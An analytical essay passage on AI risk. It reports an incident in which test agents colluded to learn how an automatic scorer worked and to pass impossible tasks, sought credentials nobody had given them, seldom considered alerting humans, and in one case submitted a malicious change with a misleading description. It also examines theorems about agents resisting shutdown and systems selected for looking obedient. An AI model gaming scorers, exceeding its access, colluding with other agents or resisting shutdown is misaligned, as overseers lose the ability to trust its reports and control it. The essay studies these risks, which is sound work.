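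OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. According to the test's designers, some 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be hacked in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Most of them hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would pass them on impossible tasks. METR looked for the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined. An agent could have several, and the most relevant were these:

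| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This is evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and they sought access and credentials that nobody had given them because these might help. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A comment apparently posted in reply suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can be useful for that. That would also be an example of instrumental convergence.

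The evidence on survival is more mixed. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. This behavior doesn't fit a general drive for self-preservation. It may still fit the instrumental argument, because the agents recruiting volunteers looked for agents with little budget left, and an agent that expects to fail anyway gains little by continuing.

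The incident also bears on Thorstad's view that models trained on a wide range of situations learn roughly what people intend. On the whole, these agents understood the limits of their task but did not keep to them. They often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Yet of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. In all the records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. A few agents showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be manipulative.

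The agents seldom tried to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a short summary of the findings, illustrates the most severe cases with a malicious software change that an agent submitted with a misleading description.

All these figures are uncertain. The records were so long that the investigators relied on another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them, and they had no time to check carefully how it classified motives. About 5 per cent of the attackers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its behaviour. The percentages do not apply to AI agents in general, because most of the attackers were copies of an unusually persistent research model working without the usual safeguards against hacking.

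METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The argument for catastrophe depends on the answers to those questions. The incident did not test shutdown either. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

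An AI agent might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested, a difficulty biologists rarely face when they observe animals such as spider mites. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares research on AI alignment with aviation, where engineers design for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate because aviation has long records of failures and stable conditions. AI researchers have neither, so Navaie proposes only that the evidence should be stronger where the possible harm is greater, without applying the same number to AI.

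### When safety might arrive before catastrophe

Researchers can change a premise they cannot observe and see how much the conclusion changes. For a forecasting contest, a modeller who had worked in health economics did this with Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get the probability of catastrophe. The modeller noticed that this leaves out time, since researchers would prevent the catastrophe if they solved alignment before it happened.

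In a survey that the modeller ran in 2022, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. The answers varied widely, so alignment could still be solved in time even though its median date is later. Suppose that a catastrophe would occur in 2050, 2055 or 2060, and that researchers will solve alignment in 2045, 2061 or 2075, with all dates equally likely and independent. The median date for alignment is then six years after the median date for catastrophe, but alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairs, which reduces the risk by a third.

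The modeller turned the argument into a race between a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic, then simulated it thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent. Humanity's chances improved by less than that, because other disasters happened first in some of the runs where AI no longer caused a catastrophe.

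The model also has debatable assumptions. It treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all risk from out-of-control AI, although a method might only reduce the risk, or some developers might not use it. The modeller admits this and flaws in the survey questions, and does not claim that the model is better than Carlsmith's in general. The aim was to persuade people who argue about the probabilities in a model to examine its structure too.

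Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, questioned another part of the structure. Carlsmith's version requires several things to go wrong before there is a catastrophe, whereas Soares thinks several things may have to go right to avoid one. If six steps each have a probability of 80 per cent, all six happen 26 per cent of the time. That gives a 26 per cent risk if the steps lead to catastrophe, and a 74 per cent risk if they lead to safety. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so people have to argue about which description fits the world.

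### Adding a request to a theorem about shutdown

Theorists also change each other's assumptions. In Thornley's 2024 model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. One of his six assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. He proves from these assumptions that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

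Thorstad adds an earlier step, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that the agent values normal operation at 10, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If the probability that carrying on will cause a catastrophe is p, carrying on is worth

10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p.

If p is 0.1 per cent, carrying on is worth about 9, so the agent protects itself from shutdown. If the request raises p to 5 per cent, that value falls to about −40 and the agent prefers to be shut down. Its preference switches when p is about 1 per cent.

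Thornley's theorem remains true, but it now predicts the opposite behaviour. An agent that cared about obeying people might also violate his assumption about tampering, because it would mind having ignored a request. Both replies require the agent to care about catastrophes or human wishes. If it valued a catastrophe at 0, it would carry on unless p were 100 per cent. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects such indifference has to defend that expectation, so the dispute again depends on what training makes agents want.

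The answer affects how researchers should design agents. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference about how long a game lasts, so that they would have less reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and three in a long one. An ordinary agent will choose the long game and get three, while an indifferent agent chooses at random and averages two. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax. The loss may be well worth accepting if agents would otherwise resist shutdown, but is wasteful if they wouldn't.

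It is unclear how common such checking is in AI safety. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit, though nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Only one person classified the papers, and most were technical studies rather than theoretical arguments.

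### Can mathematics be trusted for something unprecedented?

Two researchers argued online about whether AI safety needs mathematical theory. One said that engineers can learn from failure when they build bridges, but that the consequences of failure are too serious to rely on trial and error for a spaceship to Mars or a superintelligent AI. Experiments on weaker systems help only if a theory shows what we can infer from them.

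The other replied that in a complicated environment, people either prove nothing or prove something from unrealistic assumptions. Bridges once collapsed because of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into large swings. An engineer who didn't know about resonance could have left it out and proved a bridge safe. The defender of theory answered that resonance appears even in very simple models of vibration, and that a proof covering every force within realistic limits would have covered resonance even if the engineer hadn't thought of it.

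Both points are right about bridges, because engineers know roughly which forces to expect. But an AI may do things its designers have not imagined, and nobody knows how to list the possibilities, so it is harder to tell whether a proof's assumptions are realistic.

The sceptic also gave an example in favour of rough methods that are ready in time. Someone has to say whether 21 unseen coin tosses produced more heads than tails. An easily built machine reports each toss with a 1 per cent chance of error. A perfect machine has only an even chance of being ready in time. The rough machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. Relying on the perfect machine, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time.

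The rough machine does well because its errors are independent and seldom change the majority. Errors in safety tests may not be independent. If an AI system can falsely pass one test because it can tell when it is being tested, it may falsely pass all of them, and running more will not help much. The defender of theory accepted that a mixture of imperfect models, data and informal reasoning may be best when time is short, but saw no reason to stop working towards better models.

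### Extracting models from texts with AI

Building formal models of AI-risk arguments by hand is slow. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), describes a system that uses language models to build them. The system first turns a text into a diagram of claims and the claims that support them. It then adds probabilities to make the diagram a Bayesian network, in which each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's argument and reports that it reduced weeks of work to minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

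The second stage can require information that the text doesn't contain. Suppose an author writes that there is a 60 per cent chance that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and a 50 per cent chance of a disaster if they do. The network also requires the probability of a disaster if they don't. If that is zero, the total risk is 30 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, the total is 38 per cent. A good system would ask the author for the missing probability instead of filling in a plausible number.

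Two people also extracted models by hand from Carlsmith's paper and another text. Meyer reports that they agreed on the structure but differed on the probabilities. Psychology seems to lack an experiment in which independent modellers formalize the same theory, and this is a small step towards one. But Carlsmith numbered his premises, which made the structure easier to agree on than it would be for a looser argument.

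Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so the feedback in the argument for an intelligence explosion has to be represented as a chain, with a separate copy of each variable for every time period. An automated extraction system that didn't do this could lose the feedback altogether. Automated extraction could still help people see which premises they disagree about, but it provides no new evidence for any of them.

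### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

One argument about AI comes directly from evolutionary biology. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, so it will act on AI. He expects the most successful AI agents to be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. In his account, companies and armed forces will compete by using agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power, and humanity could lose control of its future.

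Biologists already have an equation for this kind of change, which George Price published in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of a trait, w is the number of copies or offspring an individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is transmission, the average difference in the trait between an individual and its copies, weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

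Suppose we could score the selfishness of AI systems from 0 to 1. Half of them score 0.25 and half 0.75, so the average is 0.5. The selfish ones make more money and leave 1.4 copies each, while the others leave 0.6. If the copies were exact, the new average would be

(0.6 × 0.25 + 1.4 × 0.75)/2 = 0.60,

so selection contributes +0.10. But developers retrain the copies before they release them, which lowers every score by 0.15. The average falls to 0.45, and AI systems become less selfish although selection favours selfishness.

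Selection and correction pull in opposite directions here, much as relatedness and competition do in Taylor's model of altruism. In Taylor's model, though, the algebra determines how large the two effects are. The Price equation is true of any population because it only splits a total into two parts, so it can't show which part will be larger for AI. The values +0.10 and −0.15 are invented, and others give different results:

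| Situation | Selection | Transmission | Change in selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish systems spread, and developers correct them strongly | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Selfish systems spread, and competition weakens the corrections | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Obedient systems spread, and corrections are weak | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The middle row represents Hendrycks's main reason for expecting selection to win. A company that spends longer correcting its systems may lose customers to one that does not, and a country may fear falling behind its enemies. Competition then favours selfish systems and weakens efforts to correct them. AI systems can change much faster than organisms, but developers can also make corrections in every new version, so the speed of change alone does not show whether selection or correction would win.

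The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the evolution of AI is more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. People choose with foresight which systems to copy, and may prefer docile and obedient ones. Dogs, which people bred partly for such qualities, now far outnumber wolves. On this view humans decide which systems leave more copies, as well as correcting the copies, so the selection term itself may be negative, as in the bottom row. Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would necessarily favour selfishness. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they escaped human supervision and began to reproduce on their own.

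The comparison with dogs assumes that people can recognize the trait they want. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but developers judge an AI system by how it behaves in tests. If they copy the systems that look most obedient, they may favour systems that are good at looking obedient over ones that are obedient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put much of their effort into making cheating look legitimate to an automatic scorer. Retraining might lower the measured selfishness score by 0.15 but leave actual selfishness unchanged. The transmission term in the equation would then be zero, and retraining would not offset selection.

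To use the equation on real AI systems, researchers would also have to decide what counts as a copy. Biologists who study spider mites can count offspring, but one AI model may run as thousands of agents at once, and its successor may share its training data and none of its parameters. One option is to count each released model, weighted by how much people use it. Researchers could then compare how often each model exceeds its instructions with how widely it spreads, and measure how much the tendency to exceed instructions changes from one version to the next.
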